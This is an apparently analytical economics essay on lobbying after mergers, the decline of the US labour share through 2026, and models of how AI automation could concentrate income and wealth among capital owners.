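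The original result almost certainly understates the influence of middle-income voters, as its critics argued. But both sides studied the wrong rich people for the question of who keeps the gains from machines. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012 and was more likely to be two professionals than a family living on dividends. Surveys reach too few of the very wealthy to show what they wanted or whether they got it. The finding about business groups is more relevant to owners, and the replies weakened it much less.

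### Do mergers make firms more political?

The first link in Zingales's vicious circle, from market power to political power, may not hold. By Olson's logic, a few big firms will organise more easily than many small ones, but they won't necessarily want to spend more.

*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) gives a reason why merged firms might lobby more. Competing firms that win a favour from the government tend to compete away the benefit by cutting prices or producing more, while merged firms can keep it. In the standard model it uses, in which each firm chooses how much to produce, a tariff that increases demand for an industry's goods is worth about 12% more to a monopolist than to two competitors combined. If the same model is extended to twenty competitors, the monopolist gains over five times as much as all of them together. Higher prices and worse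 laws then both harm the public.

To test this, they matched mergers of American companies between 1999 and 2017 with records of lobbying and campaign contributions. A merged company would probably lobby more than either parent did simply because it is bigger, so they compared its spending with the parents' combined spending before the merger. They did this both by following the same companies over time and by comparing companies that were more and less exposed to economy-wide waves of mergers.

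Both approaches linked the average merger with a rise in lobbying of $70,000 to $180,000 every half-year, or 15% to 35%. (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti's (2025) summary for a corporate governance forum gives the same dollar amounts as annual.) The rise was larger when the merging firms were in the same industry, as the theory would suggest, and trade associations also lobbied more. Mergers made firms about two percentage points more likely to open their first in-house lobbying office, and firms that opened one kept lobbying in 87% of later periods. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

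Seeking merger approval and responding to the political attacks a larger company may attract don't seem to explain the firms' lobbying. Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that spending rose before mergers, and no increase in political risk afterwards, judging by what executives discussed on calls with investors.

McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, examined nearly a million lobbying records from the same years and found little support for the circle. Industries in which a few firms dominated sales were no more likely to have a few firms dominating lobbying, and if anything were less likely to. Concentrated industries also didn't spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying. On average, only about 39 of the 100 largest companies by revenue were also among the 100 that lobbied most. Larger firms lobbied more, but less than in proportion to their size.

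That last finding conflicts with the merger study. If a firm twice as large lobbies only 1.5 times as much, combining two equal firms should cut their total lobbying by a quarter, but Cowgill and colleagues found that it rose. Their evidence is better on this point because they followed the same firms through a merger, while McCarty and Shahshahani compared industries and firms that differ in many other ways, and describe their own work as mainly descriptive. But McCarty and Shahshahani have better evidence on the broader fear that dominant firms are crowding everyone else out of Washington. They found that lobbying was less concentrated than the markets and that smaller companies kept taking part.

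Both teams measured spending, which is only a stand-in for influence. Equitable Growth, a think tank, adds that much lobbying goes unreported and that powerful firms may become better at influencing policy in other ways. For example, a factory owner who can credibly threaten to close a district's only plant has little need for a lobbyist.

The dollar amounts are also small. An extra $140,000 to $360,000 a year would pay for one or two experienced lobbyists, and Cowgill and colleagues did not test whether those lobbyists achieved anything. The best evidence that political influence in turn increases market power is narrower, covering only merger reviews. Mihir Mehta, Suraj Srinivasan and Wanli Zhao found in *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (2020) that merging companies fared better with the American competition authorities when their local members of Congress sat on the committees that oversee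 those authorities. Favourable treatment of this kind lets a dominant firm become more dominant.

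## 1980–2022: computers, dominant firms and labour's falling share

Favourable merger reviews would do little harm if big American firms had no more power over prices and pay than in 1980. Economists disagree about whether their power has grown, and much of the argument is about why the labour share, the portion of output that goes to workers, has fallen. In American businesses outside farming, it fell from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

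The cause matters because the missing $11 could be a normal return on extra machines, or a rent that firms gained by raising prices or squeezing pay.

### A constant that began to move

For most of the twentieth century, economists treated the labour share as roughly fixed. John Maynard Keynes called its stability "a bit of a miracle" in 1939, and in 1961 Nicholas Kaldor included steady shares of wages and profits in a list of facts that any theory of growth should explain. The usual textbook formula, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas had fitted to American manufacturing in 1928, keeps the shares constant because it assumes that when machines get cheaper, firms buy just enough more of them to keep spending on machines at the same fraction of output. Under that assumption, technology could make a country richer without changing how workers and owners divided its income.

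The American figures fitted this fairly well until the end of the century. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve put the share at between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and said it began to fall in 2001. The share briefly went higher, reaching 66.2% at the end of 1960, and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026).

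Elsewhere labour's share began to fall sooner. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, found that the decline began in the early 1980s and affected most countries and industries. They used company accounts data from 59 countries, 42 of which had a downward trend, and put the worldwide fall at about five percentage points. A fall that broad is hard to attribute to American antitrust policy or unions alone. But an explanation for the United States also has to account for why most of the fall there came after 2000, when computers had been spreading for two decades and private-sector unions had been shrinking for even longer.

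### Cheaper machines

Karabarbounis and Neiman argue that labour's share fell because computers made investment goods cheaper, so firms used more machines and fewer workers. The effect on labour's share depends on how readily firms replace workers with machines (the elasticity of substitution).

Suppose machines account for 35% of a competitive firm's costs and become 25% cheaper. If the elasticity is 1.25, the firm uses about 43% more machines for each unit of output. Its spending on machines per unit therefore rises by about 7.5% (0.75 × 1.43 ≈ 1.075), which raises the machines' share to 37.6% and lowers labour's from 65% to 62.4%. If the elasticity is 0.7, the firm uses 22% more machines, and labour's share rises to about 68%. At the 0.2 that Allen estimated for Britain in 1810, cheaper machines would have raised labour's share even more.

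Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, and conclude that cheaper investment goods explain roughly half of the worldwide fall in labour's share. In *Trends in Factor Shares*, they describe basing this estimate on a comparison of trends across countries and industries. The labour share had fallen further where investment goods had become cheaper faster. They acknowledge that other estimates are generally below one. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, for instance, used data from individual American factories in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021) and put the elasticity for manufacturing as a whole between 0.5 and 0.7.

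Long-run comparisons between countries may detect substitution that studies of existing factories miss, because redesigning a production line takes time. They may also reflect other changes in the same places, such as opening to trade. Since many estimates of the elasticity of substitution are below one, half of the decline in labour's share seems too much to attribute to cheap equipment.

### Machines that take over tasks

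Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo think the price of machines matters less than what machines can do. In their models, production consists of many tasks, and automation moves some of them from workers to machines. If a product takes ten tasks of equal cost and people do seven, automating one of those seven cuts labour's share from 70% to 60%, however poorly machines and people substitute for each other in the remaining tasks. New kinds of work can reverse the loss, as when firms that stopped employing typists started employing web designers.

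*Automation and New Tasks* (2019) uses American industry data to estimate how much automation reduced the demand for labour and how much new tasks raised it. Between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. On these figures, about a third of the deterioration came from the slowdown in new tasks and the rest from faster automation.

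Acemoglu and Restrepo can't observe tasks directly, so they infer automation from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the price of capital don't explain. An industry whose firms had merged and raised prices could therefore look like one that had automated. Their evidence on industrial robots is more direct. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4%, but the United States had too few robots to explain much of the national trend.

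Automation's effect on inequality among workers may have been larger. Axios' *How automation led to stagnant wages and inequality* (2021) reports an estimate that 50% to 70% of the change in the American wage structure since 1980 came from relative wage losses among workers exposed to automation. Men who never finished high school earned 15% less in real terms than in 1980.

### The premium that a machine removes

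Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, add that employers have the most reason to automate jobs in which workers earn a rent. The translators in the earlier example were paid $100, while their next best job paid $70. A machine that does the work for $80 saves the employer $20. But it uses $80 of resources to free labour worth only $70 elsewhere, so the country is $10 worse off. The employer still buys it because the translators' $30 rent is a cost to the firm but not to society.

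Using American data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for 52% of the increase in inequality between groups of workers, such as those with and without degrees. Lost wage premiums made up a fifth of that contribution, or about ten percentage points. They also estimate that the wasteful replacement of well-paid workers offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation.

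This would mean that the country gave up a great deal of equality for very little extra output. The estimate depends on treating pay differences between apparently similar workers as rents. Part of the evidence is that pay became more equal within the groups most exposed to automation, as it would if machines had taken the jobs that paid unusually well. But some of those workers may have earned more because they were better at the job in ways no survey records. If so, less of their lost pay was rent, and the waste was smaller. The direction of the effect still seems right, because good wages in union factories gave firms an obvious reason to install robots there.

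### Sales moving to firms with few workers

The labour share can fall without any firm changing how it divides its income. If two firms of equal size pay workers 70% and 50% of their income, the average is 60%. If the second firm grows until it makes 80% of sales, the average falls to 54%.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that labour's share fell mostly because the most productive firms grew larger. Online shopping, price comparison and global markets made it easier for customers to find the best supplier, so these firms won more of the business. They spread the cost of head offices and software over more sales, and so need fewer workers per dollar of sales. If they are right, sales should have become concentrated in fewer firms, labour's share should have fallen most in the industries where that happened, and the fall should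 have come from large firms growing rather than from the typical firm paying workers a smaller share.

American census records of individual firms since 1982 supported the predictions, and a similar pattern appeared abroad. In the average retail industry, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 15% to about 30% over thirty years. In manufacturing the increase was smaller, from 38% to 43%.

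Leading firms may not stay in front for long. Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent followed American factories in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (2021) and found that those with very low labour shares typically drifted back towards normal within five to eight years. A company could stay ahead for longer, though, by owning a succession of such factories.

### Better firms or protected ones?

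A firm can dominate its industry because it is better or because rivals can't get in. Concentration figures look the same either way, so prices and output are more informative. When a more efficient firm comes to dominate a market, buyers usually get lower prices or better products and the industry sells more. If barriers keep rivals out, prices stay high and output stagnates.

Autor and colleagues found that concentrating industries had faster productivity growth and more patents, which suggests that concentration reflected efficiency. Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon argue in *From Good to Bad Concentration?* (2019) that this was true mainly of the 1990s, and that after 2000 concentration went with higher prices, weak investment and slow productivity growth. Philippon often compares mobile phone bills in the United States and France, which had the same technology.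 French bills fell sharply after regulators licensed a fourth network, which opened in 2012.

Rising national concentration also doesn't necessarily mean that buyers have fewer choices. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021) that concentration had fallen in many local markets. When a grocery chain opens shops in hundreds of towns, its national market share rises, but each town gains another place to shop.

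Studies of single industries give the best evidence, but their findings differ. Paul Grieco, Charles Murry and Ali Yurukoglu found that markups on new cars in the United States fell between 1980 and 2018, and that buyers gained from better cars. In *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences* (2025), Hendrik Döpper and colleagues estimated that markups across more than a hundred types of supermarket and household product rose by about 30% between 2006 and 2019, mainly because production costs fell while real prices rose slightly. If so, the makers of these products kept essentially all of the cost saving, as the single owner did in the translation example. The researchers inferred costs from how shoppers responded to prices rather than observing them directly.

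### From the markup to the labour share

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), by Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, makes the best-known claim that market power has risen. It estimates that the average markup among American listed companies rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. Economists can test this claim against the labour share, because under simple assumptions the markup determines the labour share.

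A hypothetical firm makes 100 units at a marginal cost of $1 each. Its labour elasticity is 0.7, so 1% more labour would add 0.7% to output, or 0.7 units. Making those units any other way would cost $0.70, so a firm that minimises its costs hires until 1% more labour costs $0.70. Its whole wage bill is therefore $70. With constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), the elasticity for capital must be 0.3, so capital costs $30 and the total cost is $100.

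If the firm charges $1.21 a unit, it takes in $121. Workers get 70/121 of that, and pure profit is 21/121. In general, if *μ* is the markup,

labour share = 0.7 ÷ *μ*

pure profit share = 1 − 1 ÷ *μ*.

| Markup | Workers | Normal return on capital | Pure profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 1.21 | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| 1.61 | 43% | 19% | 38% |

The estimated rise in markups should have cut labour's share by about 15 points and more than doubled pure profit, to 38% of sales. But the official labour share fell by less than ten points over the period, and Susanto Basu objects in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?* (2019) that profits on this scale do not appear in the national accounts. The mismatch is larger for firms that buy materials. If a firm spends half of its sales revenue on materials, a profit of 38% of sales is 76% of the value it adds, leaving only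 24% for its workers and its normal return combined.

The markup estimates could still be right if returns to scale are not constant. A software company might spend $1 billion writing a program that costs almost nothing to copy. Its markup is enormous, but most of it covers the cost of writing the program. De Loecker and colleagues accept that overheads have grown, and estimate that profits rose from 1% of sales to 8%, rather than from 17% to 38% as constant returns would imply. But an 8% profit is consistent with a markup of 1.61 only if average cost is about 48% above marginal cost. The same calculation gives a gap of about 20% for 1980. Some firms surely have economies of scale that large, but most estimates for American industry as a whole are far smaller.

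The accounts they used may also exaggerate the rise. They compared each company's sales with its "cost of goods sold", roughly the direct cost of production, and multiplied the ratio by an elasticity of about 0.85. A company with $100 of sales and $70 of these costs has a measured markup of 0.85 × 100/70, or 1.21. If it replaces $10 of factory labour with $10 of software and marketing, which accountants list under overheads, its total costs and profit stay the same but its measured markup rises to 1.42. James Traina showed in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018) that most of the rise disappears if overheads count as a cost of production. That method probably understates the rise, because some overheads, such as a head office, don't grow with every unit sold.

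Even in De Loecker and colleagues' figures, the median company's markup hardly changed. The increase came from firms with already high markups raising them further and gaining a larger share of sales. Markups at the top have very likely risen, though by less than the headline figure, and some of the increase covers spending that also benefits buyers.

### Barkai's pure profits

In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai, 2020), Simcha Barkai tried to measure profit directly, without using markups. He estimated what American companies outside finance would have had to pay for their capital by multiplying its value by the return that investors required. Whatever remains after wages, taxes and that cost is pure profit. AcaWiki's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* lists the results from his first draft.

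| Share of companies' output | 1984 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 65.3% | 58.6% |
| Required return on capital | 24.2% | 16.9% |
| Pure profit | 2.2% | 15.7% |
| Indirect taxes | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Labour and capital costs both fell as shares of income, and profit's share rose by the same amount. A later draft, Barkai (2018), estimated the increase in profit at over $1.2 trillion in 2014, or about $15,000 per employee. If capital's share did fall, Karabarbounis and Neiman cannot be right about the United States, because they argued that cheaper machines lowered labour's share by leading firms to spend more of their income on capital. Barkai also found that labour's share fell most in industries where a few firms had gained a larger share of sales.

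Most of the fall in capital costs comes from the fall in interest rates, which were exceptionally high in 1984. Barkai based the required return on bond yields, but people who buy machines want a higher return than bondholders to compensate for the risk, and the premium they want may have grown. If capital is worth twice a year's output, adding three percentage points to the required return moves 6% of output from pure profit to capital costs. That alone would cut the 2014 profit share from 15.7% to under 10%.

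The trend in profits also depends on the starting date. In *70 Years of US Corporate Profits*, Barkai and Benzell (2018) extended the method back to 1946. The profit share fell until the early 1980s and has risen since, but in 2015 it was still below its level just after the Second World War. Yet American pay kept up with productivity in the postwar years. Either high pure profits are compatible with widely shared growth, or the method is misleading for periods when interest rates were low. Karabarbounis and Neiman suspect the second. In *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2018), they found that profits measured this way rise when interest rates fall, a pattern that competition alone seems unlikely to explain.

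### When workers lose the rent

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers think that firms have taken over rents that workers used to receive, and that economists have mistaken these for new rents. A firm might sell a product for $100 that would cost $70 to make if it paid workers only what they could earn elsewhere, leaving a rent of $30. When its union is strong, workers get $20 of that, so costs are $90 and the firm keeps $10. If the union weakens and workers get only $5, costs fall to $75 and the firm keeps $25. The ratio of price to cost rises from 1.11 to 1.33, and a researcher might conclude that the firm had gained market power, although its price had not changed.

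In *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power* (2020), Stansbury and Summers measured American workers' power by adding up the extra pay they got from belonging to a union, working for a large firm or being in a high-paying industry, compared with similar workers elsewhere. The total fell from about 12% of the output of nonfinancial companies in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s, which is enough to explain most of the fall in labour's share. They blame the decline of unions, a lower real minimum wage, shareholder pressure and more ruthless management.

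Their theory that workers lost bargaining power also fits the late 2010s, when unemployment was low but inflation barely moved. Workers with strong bargaining power tend to push up wages, and then prices, when jobs are plentiful. Industries whose workers had lost more of the extra pay that came from bargaining power saw bigger falls in the labour share and bigger rises in profitability, and the lost pay predicted these changes better than market concentration did. Much of the fall in the labour share was in manufacturing, where foreign competition makes growing monopoly power unlikely.

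The theory explains less well why labour's share fell in so many countries, including some where unions remained strong. It also leaves open what weakened the workers. If a firm can credibly threaten to install a robot or move to Mexico, workers lose bargaining power without any change in labour law, so the lost wage premiums that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe are partly the same money as the rents that this theory says moved from workers to owners. Still, the evidence for such a transfer in the United States is fairly strong, and breaking up large firms would not reverse it.

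### What counts as profit

Some of the fall comes from a change in accounting. Statisticians used to treat a company's spending on writing software for its own use as an everyday cost. They now count the software as an investment, which raises measured output. A company with $100 of output and a $65 wage bill has a labour share of 65%. If $10 of the software it wrote also counts as output, labour's share falls to 59%, without anyone's pay changing. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng calculate in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020) that this treatment accounts for the entire American decline. Their result depends on assigning all of the extra output to owners. The income is still real, since somebody owns the software and collects what it earns.

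A dentist who owns a practice can take her income as salary or as profit. After a 1986 tax reform, many owners switched to forms of business in which profit was taxed more lightly. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick found in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019) that profits at such firms fell by about three quarters when an owner retired or died young, so most of the profit was a reward for the owner's work. In a later paper they attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 1978 to this relabelling of pay as profit. These owners are mostly well off, so counting that profit as labour income would raise the labour share without reducing inequality.

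The official series has a similar problem with the self-employed, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes they earn the same hourly wage as employees. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013) attributed about a third of the fall in labour's share up to then to this assumption. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* instead splits proprietors' income between labour and capital in the same proportions as other income. Measured this way, labour's share is steadier up to 2000 but still lower afterwards.

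Housing is the other common objection. Matthew Rognlie showed in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) that, after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out assets, housing accounted for nearly all of the long-run rise in capital's share in the large rich economies. National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves, so more expensive housing raises capital income even if no company earns more. This is a strong argument against blaming machines for the long-run rise, but housing can't explain the fall from 63.9% to 52.8%, because that series leaves out owner-occupied homes.

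These corrections overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake. They shrink the fall before 2000 much more than the fall since.

### What made shares valuable

A small change in labour's share can make a large difference to shareholders. If wages go from 70% of output to 68% and profits go from 10% to 12%, workers lose about 3% of their income and shareholders gain 20%.

Between 1989 and 2017 the real value of American company shares per person grew by 7.2% a year, enough to multiply it by seven. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) attributes 40% of the increase to income moving to shareholders, mainly from workers, and only 25% to economic growth. It attributes the remaining 35% to lower interest rates and to investors demanding less compensation for risk. Between 1952 and 1988 the value of shares grew only a third as much, but economic growth accounted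 for a far larger part of the increase.

A 2019 draft put the shareholders' gain at 54% instead of 40%, so the estimate is sensitive to the model. The calculation also doesn't identify what moved the income, which could have been robots, monopoly, weak unions or lower corporate taxes. Lobbying's contribution to those taxes is uncertain for the reasons given earlier. But the calculation shows that much of the wealth shareholders gained did not require the economy to produce more. The richest tenth of households own about 87% of shares, so most of that wealth went to them.

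### The record low of 2026

Labour's share fell from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, already a record low, to 52.8% in the second. Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the fall to a productivity boom that had outpaced wages, but the official figures for the second quarter suggest rising prices instead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) initially estimated that hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7% and productivity at only 1.4%, so the labour cost of each unit of output rose. Labour's share can then fall only if businesses raise their prices even faster. Pay after inflation fell at a rate of 3.1%, which implies that consumer prices were rising at about 6% a year. Corporate profits grew by 9% in the quarter, according to Crosby.

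The third quarter looks more like a productivity boom. Output per hour rose at a 3.6% rate and labour costs per unit fell by 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits came to 49.6% of all income earned in the country, and that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. This measure of workers' share is lower than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' because it covers the whole economy, including the imputed rent on people's homes, and counts none of the income of the self-employed as pay.

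Under the markup formula, either higher markups or automation could explain these figures, so they can't establish who is gaining, or how. If the labour elasticity is still 0.7, the fall in labour's share since 2000 implies that the average markup has risen from about 1.10 to 1.33 and pure profit from 9% to 25% of output. If markups haven't changed, the same fall implies that the elasticity has dropped to about 0.58, because machines now do work that people used to do. More competition could help restore labour's share in the first case but would do little in the second, where owners may be earning no more than a normal return on a much larger stock of machines.

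## 2017–2026: models of an economy in which machines can replace workers

If machines are the main reason labour's share has fallen, it could fall much further. No country has yet had machines that could do most people's jobs, so economists have had to use models to explore the possibility. Their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions about which things people can make more of, who owns those things and how fast they wear out.

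### Machines that count as workers

In the 2017 paper by Korinek and Stiglitz, a new technology moves income in two ways. Its inventors earn a surplus, like the machine owner's $59 in the translation example. It also changes wages and the value of assets, which moves income between people who had no part in the invention. To isolate this effect, they assume that a machine worker can do anything a human can. Output *Y* then depends on equipment *K* and on the total number of workers, human (*H*) and machine (*M*):

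*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*).

Suppose 100 people produce $100 of goods. They receive two thirds of that, and the owners of their equipment receive one third. Now add ten machine workers but no extra equipment. If all workers, human and machine, together still receive two thirds, as in the Cobb–Douglas formula, incomes change as follows.

| | Before | With ten machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | $66.70 | $64.60 |
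| Owners of the machine workers | $0 | $6.50 |
| Owners of the equipment | $33.30 | $35.50 |
| Total | $100 | $106.60 |

The machine workers earn $6.50 for their owners. Each worker now has less equipment, so human pay falls by 3%. The owners of the equipment gain $2.20 without doing anything, nearly all of it from the human workers.

The higher return then encourages people to build more equipment. Once there is 10% more of it, human pay is back where it started. If machine workers and equipment keep multiplying together, the human share of income falls towards zero, even though pay is no lower than at the start. Korinek and Stiglitz think this would not be too bad for workers who care only about their own income, not about how it compares with other people's. The transition could still be painful, since research they cite by Andrew Berg and colleagues suggests that equipment may take decades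 to catch up.

Workers do worse if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Suppose labour starts with $60 of the $100, equipment with $30 and land with $10, and that the number of workers (now mostly machines) and the amount of equipment both grow tenfold. With the same kind of formula, output grows only about eightfold, so pay per worker falls by a fifth, and the original human workers get $48 instead of $60. Landlords' income rises from $10 to $79. Once labour is no longer scarce, the gains go to the owners of whatever is still scarce. Workers may also lose as tenants, because newly rich people can outbid them for homes in popular places.

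### When the winners could compensate the losers

The landlords in this example could cover the workers' whole loss with about 18% of their extra rent. Taxing that rent would not reduce output, because the amount of land stays the same whoever collects the rent. Nor would taxing the windfall to owners of equipment built before the machine workers arrived. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that, as long as a government can tax such gains, even a technology that replaces workers completely can leave everyone better off.

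In practice this windfall, like any other rent, is hard to separate from a normal return. If a tax that hits both reduces output enough, the government may be unable to leave workers as well off as before, and workers would then have good reason to oppose the technology. A government that cannot make direct transfers might instead shorten patents so that prices fall sooner, though this would probably lead to fewer inventions.

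Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that compensation is a substitute for insurance that nobody could buy. People who did not yet know whether they would become workers or inventors would have wanted to insure against automation, and if they had been able to, the inventors would now be paying the workers. But by the time anyone could describe AI well enough to write such a contract, the risk was already real and the premium would have been high. This is a good answer to the claim that compensation interferes with the market, though it does not make the winners any more willing to pay.

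### Multiplying capital by sixteen

Human and machine workers are perfect substitutes in that model. Most research on the labour share deals with less extreme cases, using the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose capital gets one third of income, so that it earns half as much as labour. If the amount of capital per worker then grows 16-fold and the elasticity is *σ*,

capital income ÷ labour income = ½ × 16^((*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*).

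With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is ½ and the square root of 16 is 4, so capital now earns twice as much as labour, or 67% of income. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, and capital earns 1/32 as much as labour, or 3% of income. The standard production function behind this formula also gives output, pay and the return on capital.

| Elasticity | Capital share | Output | Pay per worker | Return on each unit of capital |
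|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | × 1.5 | × 2.1 | −99% |
| 1 | 33% | × 2.5 | × 2.5 | −84% |
| 2 | 67% | × 4 | × 2 | −50% |

Pay roughly doubles at both extremes. With an elasticity of 2, workers' share of income halves, but the economy quadruples, so a collapsing labour share does not necessarily mean falling wages. The machine workers in the earlier example lowered pay because they were extra labour, not extra equipment. With an elasticity of 0.5, capital would never grow this much, because people would stop investing long before the return had fallen by 99%. That is why economists used to think wealth accumulation corrected itself.

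### Piketty's spiral

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more than other people and earn higher returns. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Extra tools were of little use without workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, each unit earned less and workers were paid more. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which found robustly that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour in the United States. Capital would no longer need workers if robots could do everything workers do, including building more robots. The return on capital could then stay high however much of it there was, and capital's share of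 income would approach 100%.

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be as unequal as ownership. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The highest figure on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Some 42% of Americans owned no shares at all in 2022. The poorer half of the population holds about half of its wealth in property, mostly ordinary homes, which contribute nothing to making robots or electricity. (The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.)

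Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 10% a year. One reinvests 80% of its income and the other 40%, so their fortunes grow by 8% and 4%. After 50 years, the first family is 6.6 times as rich as the second. Breaking up companies would not slow this process, because neither family has market power or earns more than the normal return. In the past, such fortunes would have pushed down the return on capital and raised wages, which would have limited the gap.

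The gap would widen faster if the rich also earned higher returns. Companies grow fastest while they are young and private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of assets that small investors cannot value, such as unpublished technology. AI might reverse this trend by making such assets easier to value or small savings easier to pool. New founders have also regularly displaced people with inherited wealth, but if AI systems founded companies instead, the owners of those systems would own the new companies too.

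Trammell and Patel conclude that, without heavy redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to whichever of their heirs save the most. They don't say when this would happen. Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that wars, confiscation and reckless heirs will no longer break up large fortunes, a strong assumption for a period of such upheaval.

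### Does the capital share have to reach 100%?

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied that a rising capital share requires much weaker assumptions than one that reaches 100%. He finds it plausible that AI will make capital a better substitute for labour and so raise its share for a while. For the share to approach 100%, as Trammell and Patel describe, people must also want to keep accumulating capital forever. They will do so only if the return stays above what savers need, however much capital there already is.

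Savers need a return that covers depreciation (the value that machines lose each year) plus a reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year. Suppose capital is worth three years' output and gets a third of income, so it earns 11% a year before depreciation. If savers want 4% and machines lose 5% of their value a year, the return has to be at least 9%. With an elasticity of 2, the return would fall toward 3.7% if capital kept accumulating, so accumulation stops when the return reaches 9%. Capital's share of income is then only 41%.

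If machines also become three times as productive, the return never falls below the 11% mark. Savers need only 9%, so accumulation never stops and capital's share approaches 100%. But rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that AI computing equipment loses 18% of its value a year. Savers then need a return of 22%, and capital's share stops rising at about 50%.

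| Elasticity of 2 in every case | Lowest possible return | Return savers need | Where capital's share ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's machines | 3.7% | 9% | 41% |
| Machines three times as productive | 11% | 9% | near 100% |
| The same, but losing 18% of their value a year | 11% | 22% | about 50% |

Even with an elasticity above one, the outcome depends on how productive machines become, how fast they go out of date and how patient savers are. A shortage of land or energy could also stop the process by making each extra machine less useful. Trammell and Patel think this limit is a long way off, since only about 5% of world income goes to natural resources and that share shows little sign of rising.

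Albrecht also says that labour would become worthless if machines could replace people perfectly. That goes too far, because in Korinek and Stiglitz's model such a worker still earns what it would cost to hire the machine. Depending on that cost, the wage may be decent or less than the worker needs to live on.

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter *Stratechery*, doubted the premise in *AI and the Human Condition* (2026). He expects people to keep wanting things from other people, which would create new jobs even if AI could do all the old ones. If he is right, human work would stay scarce as everything else became cheap, and Trammell and Patel agree that labour's share of income could even rise in an economy that still needs people for something important. Whether it does depends on how much the owners of machines choose to spend on live music, teachers or waiters. They might spend a great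 deal, but people would then earn a living by selling to them, and those who had nothing the owners wanted would not benefit.

Albrecht has the stronger argument that capital's share of income would not reach 100%, but this matters less for inequality than the debate suggests. In the earlier example, the richest tenth receive half of all income when capital's share is one third. They would receive 90% if capital's share reached 100%, but more than half of that increase would occur by the time it reached 70%, when they would receive 72%.

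### What a monopoly adds

Everyone in these models charges a competitive price, but Athey and Scott Morton's model has a foreign monopolist that can charge both for each use and for access. Suppose a translation agency handles 1,000 contracts a year and AI would save it $29 on each. The supplier can take the whole $29,000 by charging $29 a contract. If a regulator caps that charge at $9, the supplier can still take the full amount by charging $20,000 for a licence. An agency also has to pay for the licence before it serves its first customer, so fewer agencies can survive and buyers have less choice. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend regulating both fees.

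They also explain how displaced workers can suffer a "double harm". Ordinarily an increase in the price of machines helps the workers who compete with them, because some firms switch back to hiring people. In their model each firm either automates a job completely or not at all, so a moderate price increase brings no jobs back. It does make goods more expensive, and the extra money leaves the country. The displaced workers' pay, which had already fallen, now buys less. This second loss is less likely if displaced workers have skills that their new employers cannot easily replace, or if people spend little on what the automated firms sell.

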